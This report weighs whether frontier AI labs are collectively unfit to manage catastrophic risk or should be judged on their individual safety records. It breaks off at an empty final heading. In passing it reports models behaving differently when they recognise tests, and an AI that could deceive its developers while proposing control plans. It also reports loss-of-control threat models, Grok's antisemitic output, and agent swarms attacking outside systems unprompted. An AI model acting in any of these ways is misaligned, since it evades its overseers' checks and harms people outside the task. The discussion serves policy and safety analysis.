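# Whether differences among frontier AI labs defeat the claim that all are unfit

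## The question, the companies and what counts as a safety record

A small number of private companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies are called frontier labs. Many have published plans for when one of their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Some critics conclude that frontier labs as a class are unfit to be in charge of catastrophic risks, whatever their individual records. This report calls that claim the blanket verdict.

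The natural reply to the claim that all frontier AI labs are unfit is that their safety records differ a good deal. A lab's safety record consists of what it has promised, disclosed and done about safety, and how its models behave in tests. Whether the differences defeat the claim depends partly on facts about the companies and partly on exactly what the critics are claiming, which people on both sides often leave vague.

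### The companies

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so "private" in this debate means "not run by a state" rather than "not publicly traded". According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and owns 26% of the company (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form for firms that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against the public good.

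Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds its models largely with advertising income. Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (O'Brien, 2026), and the business is now called SpaceXAI, though published comparisons often use the older name.

The remaining four developers are Chinese. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. All four have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

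Whether a claim about "every lab" is true can depend on which companies are counted, and that is a matter of judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades nine companies, includes the French developer Mistral and leaves out Moonshot. The index based its selection on a public leaderboard of models, evidence of continued investment and a wish to cover three continents. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten on the day of selection.

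### What the risk covers

In this report, civilisation-scale risk has three parts. One is misuse that kills very large numbers of people, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon that its makers could not have built without a model's help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It is harder to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds attackers back.

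Another is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine oversight, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think such catastrophes are implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have these abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

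The remaining part is theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call its weights. A thief who copies the file can run the model where the lab can't see it. Bengio and colleagues point out that once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it, its protections are easier to remove, and people can use it unmonitored. Much the same is true of a stolen model, except that the lab never chose to release it. A company with good intentions and well-behaved models can therefore still be the source of a disaster if its computer security is poor.

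In all three cases, most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from the lab and had no say in its decisions. Critics therefore ask whether the labs are fit, rather than leaving that judgment to customers and investors.

### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A lab sets out its plans for such risks mainly in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. Under a typical threshold, if a model can meaningfully help a novice create and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the lab will tighten its security, restrict how it deploys the model and monitor use in real time.

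Two labs can both truthfully report that they have thresholds, despite the shared vocabulary, and still have made very different commitments. In the framework versions that Bengio and colleagues compared at the end of 2025, OpenAI had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented new ones. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks, which are standardised tests. The frameworks also differed in how often the labs promised to test and in how much margin they left between a worrying test result and the threshold.

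Safeguards are technical measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A lab can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and train the model to refuse. A jailbreak is any input that gets past these measures and obtains the forbidden help. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

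### Three forms of the blanket verdict

A critic who calls frontier labs unfit as a class could mean any of three things, and each answers to different evidence.

The universal claim is that every lab fails a fixed standard of care. One lab that meets the standard would refute it, even if all the others were reckless. Differences among the labs don't refute it if every lab still falls below the standard. In a hypothetical case where managing these risks safely requires a score of 90 out of 100 and the labs score between 10 and 70, the claim is true despite the large differences among them.

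The weaker, statistical claim is that frontier labs tend to fail, because companies with similar incentives usually end up behaving in similar ways. Being a frontier lab therefore counts against a company, but one good lab does not refute the claim. If the labs' records cluster at the low end, an outsider who knows nothing else about a lab should expect a poor record. If the records vary widely, being a frontier lab predicts little, and a lab should be judged on its own record rather than the average. With only nine or ten companies, anyone can look at each in turn and has little need of a generalisation. The statistical claim is useful mainly for forecasting what individual records don't cover, such as how a lab will act under a pressure it has not yet met, or what the next company to reach the frontier will be like.

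The systemic claim is that the competing labs fail as a group, even if some of them would be careful on their own. A careless lab may cause a catastrophe that its careful rivals cannot prevent. Competition may also make careful labs less careful, since a lab that delays a release for more testing, as Bengio and colleagues note, risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Theorists have built formal race models of this process. One lab's good record does not refute the systemic claim, because its defenders already grant that some labs may have good records. Refuting it takes evidence about how the labs affect one another. The claim would fail if careful labs reliably raised their rivals to their own level, if an outside authority held every lab to an adequate minimum, or if the least careful labs lacked the means to do catastrophic harm.

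Someone can accept the systemic claim and still think well of a particular lab, since the fault then lies with the arrangement. "Unfit" is a slightly odd word for a company that behaves as well as any could in its position. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between forms of the claim. A critic says that every lab fails, hears about the best one, and replies that one good lab cannot stop a race. That may well be true, but it is a different claim. Defenders of the industry make the opposite mistake when they answer an argument about competition by citing one company's good conduct.

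### Ranking and passing

A ranking compares labs with one another, so one will come first even if all of them are unfit. Judging whether a lab is fit requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the other labs perform. The claim that all frontier labs are unfit means that none meets such a standard, so a ranking alone can neither support nor refute it.

The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards, not against each other. This brings the grades closer to a pass mark, but it does not settle which letter grade makes a company fit to hold a catastrophic risk. Each reviewer grades whole domains, such as risk assessment or information sharing, and the overall grade is the mean across six of them, so good marks for openness can make up for poor ones in preparing for extreme dangers. A critic may reasonably prefer the minimum to the mean, because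 a well-written system card does nothing to prevent theft.

The deepest disagreement in the dispute is probably over where to set the pass mark. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, and AI safety frameworks typically do not. Bengio and colleagues add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. If passing requires such an assurance, every lab fails, however much their records differ. If passing requires only the best practice now available, at least one lab passes by definition. Either standard settles whether all labs are unfit without examining their records. An argument based on the records therefore needs a standard between these two, and its author has to say where it lies and why.

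Some labs judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Whether the model passes then depends on what competitors have already released, so a standard that seemed fixed still involves a comparison with rivals.

### Four kinds of evidence, and how each can mislead

The easiest evidence to find is what companies promise in safety frameworks, pledges to governments and the statements of purpose in their charters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check the pledges that AI companies had given the US government from 2023 onwards. One passage committed companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Such wording gave the researchers no way to decide whether a company had kept its word, so they had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no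 indicators before scoring anyone. The pledges carried no penalties and no monitoring system, and a company that changes nothing can still appear to have acted. Charters have a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) says its mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but experts told the Associated Press that the company keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is doing so (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

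Disclosures, such as system cards and published test results, are more specific, but the lab chooses what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its graders cannot independently verify what companies tell them, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, a zero meant only that their search had found no sufficient public document. A lab might guard its weights very well but not disclose how, for security reasons. Scores based on disclosure tend to underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that documents itself well. They can also distort comparisons between countries, because American and European practice relies on voluntary publication, while Chinese companies work within a different system of state rules and technical standards.

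A great advantage of measuring model behaviour is that outsiders can often do it. But test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one experiment they describe, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and may behave differently then. Testers who find no jailbreak may have missed one, especially if they had little time or limited access. Outsiders also mostly test released models, while the leading labs use stronger ones internally. Even a perfect test of a model would not show how well the company protects the model file.

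That leaves what labs did when safety was costly, such as delaying a release, turning down a contract or keeping back a model. The reasoning comes from the study of costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It distinguishes four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment or sink costs at the outset, for example in testing facilities. It can also take on costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification, or spend up front on something that may earn its cost back, such as research into more interpretable models. A careless lab has little reason to accept any of these costs, so accepting them is some evidence of care. The political scientist Sarah Kreps made a similar point about public benefit corporations,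 telling the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit starts to cost money.

Even costly actions can be misread. CSET warns that signals can be noisy, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other industries. An expensive act can also have several motives. For example, a lab that is short of computing power may welcome a safety reason to postpone a launch. The same sacrifice is also harder for some companies than others, since a contract that Google could easily forgo might decide whether a start-up survives. Occasions for such sacrifices are rare, and some labs have hardly faced one, so a lab with none on its record may simply not have been tested yet.

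## The case that every lab fails, whatever its rank

People who hold the universal claim mostly agree that some labs are more careful than others. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, for example, heads the Future of Life Institute, which ranks the companies in its AI Safety Index. But they argue that even the best lab falls far short of what the risk requires. Their reasons differ, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

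### Who holds the claim, and why

Tegmark attributes the labs' failure to incentives. Kulp (2025) quotes him in *It's 'kind of jarring'* as saying that companies have an incentive to rush out products ahead of competitors "even if they have the best intentions". In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. He also blames the labs for the race itself because, in his view, they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

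Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a reviewer of the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, wrote in it that AI chief executives say they know how to build superhuman AI, yet "none can show how they'll prevent ...". Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader.

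Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest, arguing in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, they doubt that "any team using anything like modern methods" could build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) without causing a catastrophe. They apply this to the best-regarded labs too, writing that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless."

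Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until late 2023, and their complaint is about governance. They argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public good without regulation (summarised in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, 2024). In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told a Senate subcommittee that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". This position is milder than the other three. Toner grants that some companies are trying hard to do the right thing, and she recommends what she calls light-touch measures. In effect, she argues that no lab is fit to be the only judge of its own safety, which leaves room for labs to build AI under outside supervision.

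### An absolute standard

In aviation and nuclear power, regulators set numerical limits on risk, and an operator that exceeds a limit gets no credit for exceeding it by less than its competitors do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that, under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable.

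Russell wants the same for AI. In the December 2025 index he asked for proof that companies can hold the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with reactor requirements. Elsewhere, according to Koch, he compared it to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of meltdown. Estimates from inside the industry are so much higher than both figures that the hundredfold gap between them hardly affects the argument. Toner's testimony quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, as the journalist Yashar Ali (2026) reported. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, roughly ten thousand times the one-in-a-million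 limit. These are personal guesses about AI as a whole, and nobody knows how to divide them among the companies.

An example with invented numbers shows why a big lead over a rival may not help. Suppose society will tolerate a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly risk of catastrophe from each lab, and each lab's risk stays constant.

| Invented example | Yearly risk | Multiple of the limit | Risk over ten years |
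|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Lab A | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1% |
| Lab B | 1 in 20 | 50,000 | about 40% |

Lab A is fifty times safer than Lab B. To meet the standard it would have to become a thousand times safer still.

Nobody can fill in the table for real labs. Toner told the senators that there are no agreed, scientifically grounded methods for assessing what risks AI models pose. Russell avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A company that can't calculate its reactor's risk doesn't get a licence, even if the reactor happens to be safe. This argument supports the claim that no lab has shown its risk to be tolerable, which is weaker and much easier to defend than the claim that every lab's risk is intolerable. Critics sometimes argue only for the weaker claim but present the stronger one as their conclusion.

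### No demonstrated way to control more capable systems

The December 2025 index found that every company it reviewed was racing towards superintelligence or human-level AI without an explicit plan for controlling it. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw some constructive attempts, including Anthropic's filters on its models' inputs and outputs, Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and Meta's provisions on loss of control. They still judged these "entirely inadequate", and no lab scored above D+ for existential safety. They objected partly that "detection is not prevention", because much of the research looks for signs of trouble in a model's inner workings or written reasoning.

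Several labs have considered having AI systems work out how to control their successors. OpenAI built a team around this idea, but the team later collapsed. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that Anthropic now seems to treat the plan as central. They object that solving the problem probably requires understanding intelligence far better than human scientists do. An AI with that understanding would be clever enough to deceive its developers, who could not tell a sound proposal from a trap. Even if the developers caught a bad proposal, they would learn only that the AI is untrustworthy, not how to build a trustworthy one. This objection is weaker where people can check work they could not have produced, such as a formal proof. But nobody has put the whole problem of controlling a superintelligence into a form that people can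 check in that way.

Some of the most telling evidence comes from inside the top-ranked labs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its work, according to Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and, according to Ali, said that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. Within days, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

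In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to cynics who regard such warnings as marketing by arguing that researchers without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That makes the warnings hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, although the survey records researchers' opinions and doesn't measure the risk itself.

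This argument concerns systems that the labs intend to build, so it would not apply to a lab that gave up that aim. The institute lets companies choose between presenting a credible plan for control and making clear that they do not intend to build such systems. The argument also has no bearing on theft, or on whether today's models help people make weapons.

### Shared methods, shared flaws

All the frontier labs build their models in much the same way. They train a very large neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and engineers don't write the resulting behaviour themselves. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, notes that Amodei acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. If this method is flawed, every lab's models will share the flaw, and comparing the labs won't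 reveal it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Grok as an example of a lab's lack of control over its model. xAI instructed the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and it then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions, then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same lack of control at companies whose models embarrass them less often, and they call the field an alchemy rather than a science.

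Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk on what happens if the field succeeds, explains how the flaw might arise. Labs train language models to imitate people, who pursue goals. The easiest way for a system to imitate people may be to acquire human-like goals and pursue them for itself, which nobody wants a machine to do. He considers this problem intrinsic to the approach, so a lab that used it more carefully would not avoid the problem.

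The weak point in this case is that labs using the same basic method still produce models that behave quite differently. If those differences persist in far more capable systems, a careful lab's extra work matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't persist. They argue that how a company trains a system while it is still weak has little bearing on what the system will pursue once it can invent technology and create new options for itself. They compare this with human appetite, which led our ancestors to healthy meals on the savannah and leads their descendants to Oreos. The comparison shows that such a break is possible, but not how likely it is in a trained network. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a review of their book, treats the case as open, which seems right. If the argument is accepted in full, it applies to the technology rather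 than to the companies, so a government laboratory or a university training the same kind of model would fail as well.

### Each lab judges its own case

Toner and McCauley's argument starts from an unusually direct test, in which OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to overrule the chief executive but could not make their decision last. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 because research had become so expensive, but left the nonprofit's board in control to protect the mission, as Lawfare recounts. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive. More than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, he quickly returned, and most of the directors, including Toner, lost their seats, according to OODA Loop.

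Toner testified that companies need billions of dollars for computing and compete fiercely for staff, while nobody has established how much testing is enough. As a result, she said, some companies fit their safety work to the launch date, when they should set the date according to a clear safety standard. The July 2026 index found related weaknesses at the better-ranked labs. Its reviewers advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its safety advisory group, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

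OpenAI's boardroom crisis is weak evidence about the whole industry, since it is a single case and no comparable public fight has tested Anthropic's own arrangement. The general point doesn't depend on OpenAI, though, because people outside any lab that judges its own safety have no good way to know whether it has judged correctly. This is the best supported of the four arguments and also the easiest for a lab to answer. A lab would no longer be judging its own safety if it gave an independent body full access and real power to stop a release.

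### Could anyone meet the standard?

A standard that nobody could meet would rule out every organization, not only the AI labs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how such a standard can arise. Safety engineers assess a risk by combining the probability of a hazard with its severity. If the hazard is human extinction, its severity appears infinite, and even a negligible probability makes the risk unacceptable. On that reasoning, no company or government should ever work with the technology.

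Russell avoids this trap by naming a finite number, but he describes a more practical objection from companies. They say they cannot make high-confidence statements about their systems' safety, so a rule requiring such statements would only give China the lead. He replies that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements. His talk includes a mock history in which the aviation industry breeds ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds eat their passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the regulator refuses to certify them, so the breeders get Congress to abolish the rules.

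He is right that failure to show safety is normally a reason to refuse permission, however hard safety may be to show. But he doesn't establish that an AI system able to meet this standard exists. He suggests AI that must find out what people want, systems assembled from parts that engineers understand, and programs that only choose the next valid step in a proof. He concedes, though, that the first of these is still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. For now, the only sure way to meet his standard is not to build the most capable general systems. That position is coherent, and those who hold it ought to state it openly.

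*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends a less strict standard, the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which applies between the nuclear regulator's upper and lower limits. An imaginary lab with a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 would fall between those limits and could pass if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Labs A and B in the invented example would still fail because both exceed the upper limit of 1 in 10,000. The claim that every lab is unfit can therefore hold under this standard too, provided that even the safest real lab exceeds the upper limit. The insiders' estimates make that plausible but do not prove it.

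### Unfit compared with whom?

Calling every lab unfit is of little use unless someone else, or nobody, should take on the risk instead. The main proponents of this view say what they want. Tegmark would like "an FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, which would require companies to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. Toner asks for mandatory disclosure, licensed outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Yudkowsky and Soares say a company that feels forced to race should beg world leaders to stop the race. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants an outright ban. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, think market incentives have co-opted both companies and propose public ownership if investors abandon them.

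So the objection fails against these critics, but not all their remedies address all four arguments. Nationalisation would relieve the investor pressure that worries Tegmark and Toner, but state employees would still train networks by the same methods. An approval agency would stop labs from judging themselves, but it would need tests that Toner says science can't yet supply. Until it had them, it would have to refuse everything or guess. A ban answers all four arguments if governments can enforce it on everyone. Supporters of a ban ask labs to show that they can control what they build, and they likewise have to show that governments can enforce it.

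### What a uniform fail leaves out

In the invented example both labs fail, yet over ten years one has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other about 40%. Anyone who has to choose between them, such as a ministry buying a model or an engineer weighing two job offers, needs to know about that difference, which a "fail" alone doesn't show.

The best reply is Tegmark's own practice of having his institute publish grades as well as warnings. He told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the exercise was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. More than half of them now answer the institute's survey, though almost none showed any interest at first. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that such comparisons benefit Anthropic because observers are "grading on a curve". They say a company in a normal industry would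 win no praise for restraint while endangering billions of people. They have a point about the praise, but publishing the pass mark next to the ranking would deal with it.

On these critics' view, every lab that builds a superintelligence would produce the same outcome, so a ranking could tell us little about that risk. That reasoning doesn't extend to model theft or to models helping people make biological weapons, because a lab's security and safeguards can already affect those risks. Even if a critic is right that every lab fails, they may still need each lab's record to decide how to respond to that lab.

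## The case for judging each lab by its own record

Tegmark and other critics who judge every lab unfit still find the individual records useful. Defenders of individual judgement go further and think a lab's own conduct should determine how far customers, employees and governments trust it. The people who have argued this at greatest length work for Anthropic, which expects to compare well with other labs.

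Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky have a large financial interest in Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes it as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Amodei co-founded the company and runs it. Karnofsky advises it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic was worth $60 billion around the time he joined (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about his financial interest legitimate and told listeners to check whether his arguments made sense instead of trusting him.

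### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully companies train their models, look inside them, guard them against misuse and hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a careful lab is less likely to cause a disaster. He also claims that a careful lab makes its rivals more careful, a process he calls a race to the top.

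A lab can influence its rivals in several ways. It can pay to develop a safety measure and then publish it, which gives the others less reason to go without. Karnofsky compares this to solar power, where heavy early spending on research produced a clean technology that could compete on price. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which took a good deal of work to make usable and more to bring down their cost. A lab can also influence rivals through recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. A lab that publishes what it learns about its own models also gives governments better grounds for regulating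 all labs' models.

Copying and publication can work even if nobody thinks better of the lab that went first. Pressure from recruits, customers and the press works only if they tell the labs apart, so this part of the theory depends on judging each lab individually. Amodei gives no figures for this pressure. A rival that shows interest in a safety practice while trying to recruit a candidate may lose interest once the candidate has gone elsewhere. Amodei's recollections can't settle whether rivals copied good practice, which is a question for the historical evidence.

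He admits that although the leading company puts more pressure on its rivals to improve, its lead also speeds up the whole field.

### Fairness

A company should answer for its own acts, not its competitors'. Critics of the labs often accept this in practice. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, made nine complaints against Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. The two men disagreed about the balance of Anthropic's record, but both judged the company by its own acts.

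If each lab is judged by its own record, it also can't excuse its conduct by saying that other labs do the same. Amodei came close to making that excuse when, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he dismissed four of Calvin's complaints as ordinary business, including one about deals for $500 billion of computing power.

Fairness matters more when assigning blame than when granting permission. It would be unjust to blame Anthropic for a rival's accident, but refusing to let it run a catastrophic risk is not a punishment, because no company has a right to run one. Licensing authorities in other industries commonly expect applicants to show that they qualify, though they assess each one separately. Fairness therefore supports judging each lab individually, without presuming that it will pass.

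Blaming one lab can also miss a cause it shares with others. Earlier in 2026, in what is known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier lab to act as if this one had happened to it. His warning is a notable concession to critics who think the labs share a flaw, because he is the best-known advocate of distinguishing among labs.

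### Whom to trust, and with what

A ministry choosing a model and an engineer choosing a job both need more than a verdict that every lab is unfit, and they need to know different things. The ministry will ask about computer security if the model will handle its secrets, while the engineer may want to know whether a lab's leaders would stop if the safety team told them to. A public health authority cares more about whether users can talk the model into helping with a pathogen. One lab could do well on security and badly on the other two.

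Karnofsky thinks outsiders can learn enough from the news to judge a lab. He would show a recruit about twenty things Anthropic has done and compare them with what its competitors did. He uses competitors as the standard because a company trying to succeed will never behave like a charity. He advises eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety to join the most responsible lab they can find, and the rest to go where safety staff are scarcer. He argues that if most of them went to the worst companies, carelessness would become an advantage in hiring.

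Writers who don't speak for any lab also distinguish among them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which hurt its own interests, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still considers inadequate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay hostile to Amodei's proposals, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but denies that the same is true of Altman or Musk.

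Karnofsky advises people without the time to weigh twenty items to trust no AI company at all. For most of the public, that amounts to adopting the blanket verdict as a rule of thumb. The advice is sensible, but it limits the argument from information to people who can do the reading or rely on someone who has.

### Why care has to pay

If a verdict on the labs ignores conduct, it gives them no reason to behave well. Suppose a lab has a business worth $10 billion, and taking proper care would cost $1 billion but lower the chance that customers desert it or a regulator closes it down by 20 percentage points. Care would then save the lab an expected $2 billion, leaving it $1 billion better off. But if customers and regulators treat all labs alike, care no longer changes the lab's chance of losing its business, so the lab has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion.

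| Invented example | Cost | Expected business saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, each lab judged on its record | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion gain |
| Care, all labs judged alike | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion loss |
| Pretence of care, never exposed | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | $1.8 billion gain |
| Pretence of care, exposed half the time | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion gain |

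Real outsiders will base their judgement of a lab only partly on its own conduct. The lab's saving from taking care shrinks in proportion, and with these numbers the lab no longer gains from care once its own conduct counts for less than half of the judgement. The saving disappears entirely if outsiders give every lab the same verdict, whether favourable or unfavourable.

Some of the benefit of care would not depend on other people's opinion, although the example assumes that all of it does. A lab that avoids wrecking its own systems benefits regardless of what anyone thinks of it, and if half of the 20 points came from that, care would break even under a class verdict. A shared penalty would also motivate careful labs to press careless ones to improve, if they had a way to do so.

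This argument leaves the universal claim largely intact. A critic can say that every lab now fails and still reward the first one to pass, in which case each lab's conduct matters a great deal. But a lab that had to spend $8 billion on passing to save $2 billion would not try, so a critic who wants progress from it would do better to reward partial steps as well. The lab in the example also counts only its own $10 billion, while the victims of a catastrophe could lose everything. Reputation therefore gives the lab reason to take only as much care as protects its business, which may be far less than the public needs.

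Karnofsky's favourite precedent is the campaigns for cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy, the funder he used to run, paid for campaigns that pressed grocers and fast-food companies, one firm at a time, to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many promised quickly, and he puts adherence at around 50%, maybe more. He considers it Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. The campaigns worked because the measure was cheap, and he thinks much of the effort in AI will go into finding equally cheap measures. His interviewer pointed out that xAI had kept operating and apparently hiring after Grok produced antisemitic output. Karnofsky conceded that some companies would lag behind, and said that reaching a low level of risk would also require government rules.

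### Records that the labs partly write themselves

The last two rows of the table cover the case where outsiders can't tell whether a lab is careful or only pretending to be. If a lab can pretend convincingly for $0.2 billion, pretending earns more than being careful. If a lab that is caught loses only the benefit of seeming careful, inspectors would have to catch the pretence more than 40% of the time for real care to earn more.

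Companies do shape their own records. Mowshowitz's list of Calvin's complaints includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists with an employee's access who check whether a lab keeps its commitments and who report incidents. He suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Karpf doubts that they can stay independent. He argues that because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, evaluators on ordinary pay will end up applying for one, and evaluators on matching pay would depend on the same funders as the lab. Amodei cites the supervisors who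 work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Karpf's objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but somewhat weaker against the outline of a law that Amodei published two months later, which would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Even under such a law, somebody would have to pay the evaluators well and keep them from going straight to jobs at the companies they had evaluated.

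The records are also short. A lab that lapses on one hard choice in ten has about a 35% chance of getting through ten such choices without a lapse, if the choices are independent. No frontier lab has faced enough hard choices in public for a clean record to rule out that lapse rate, and Anthropic's record isn't clean.

### Good conduct before the stakes rose

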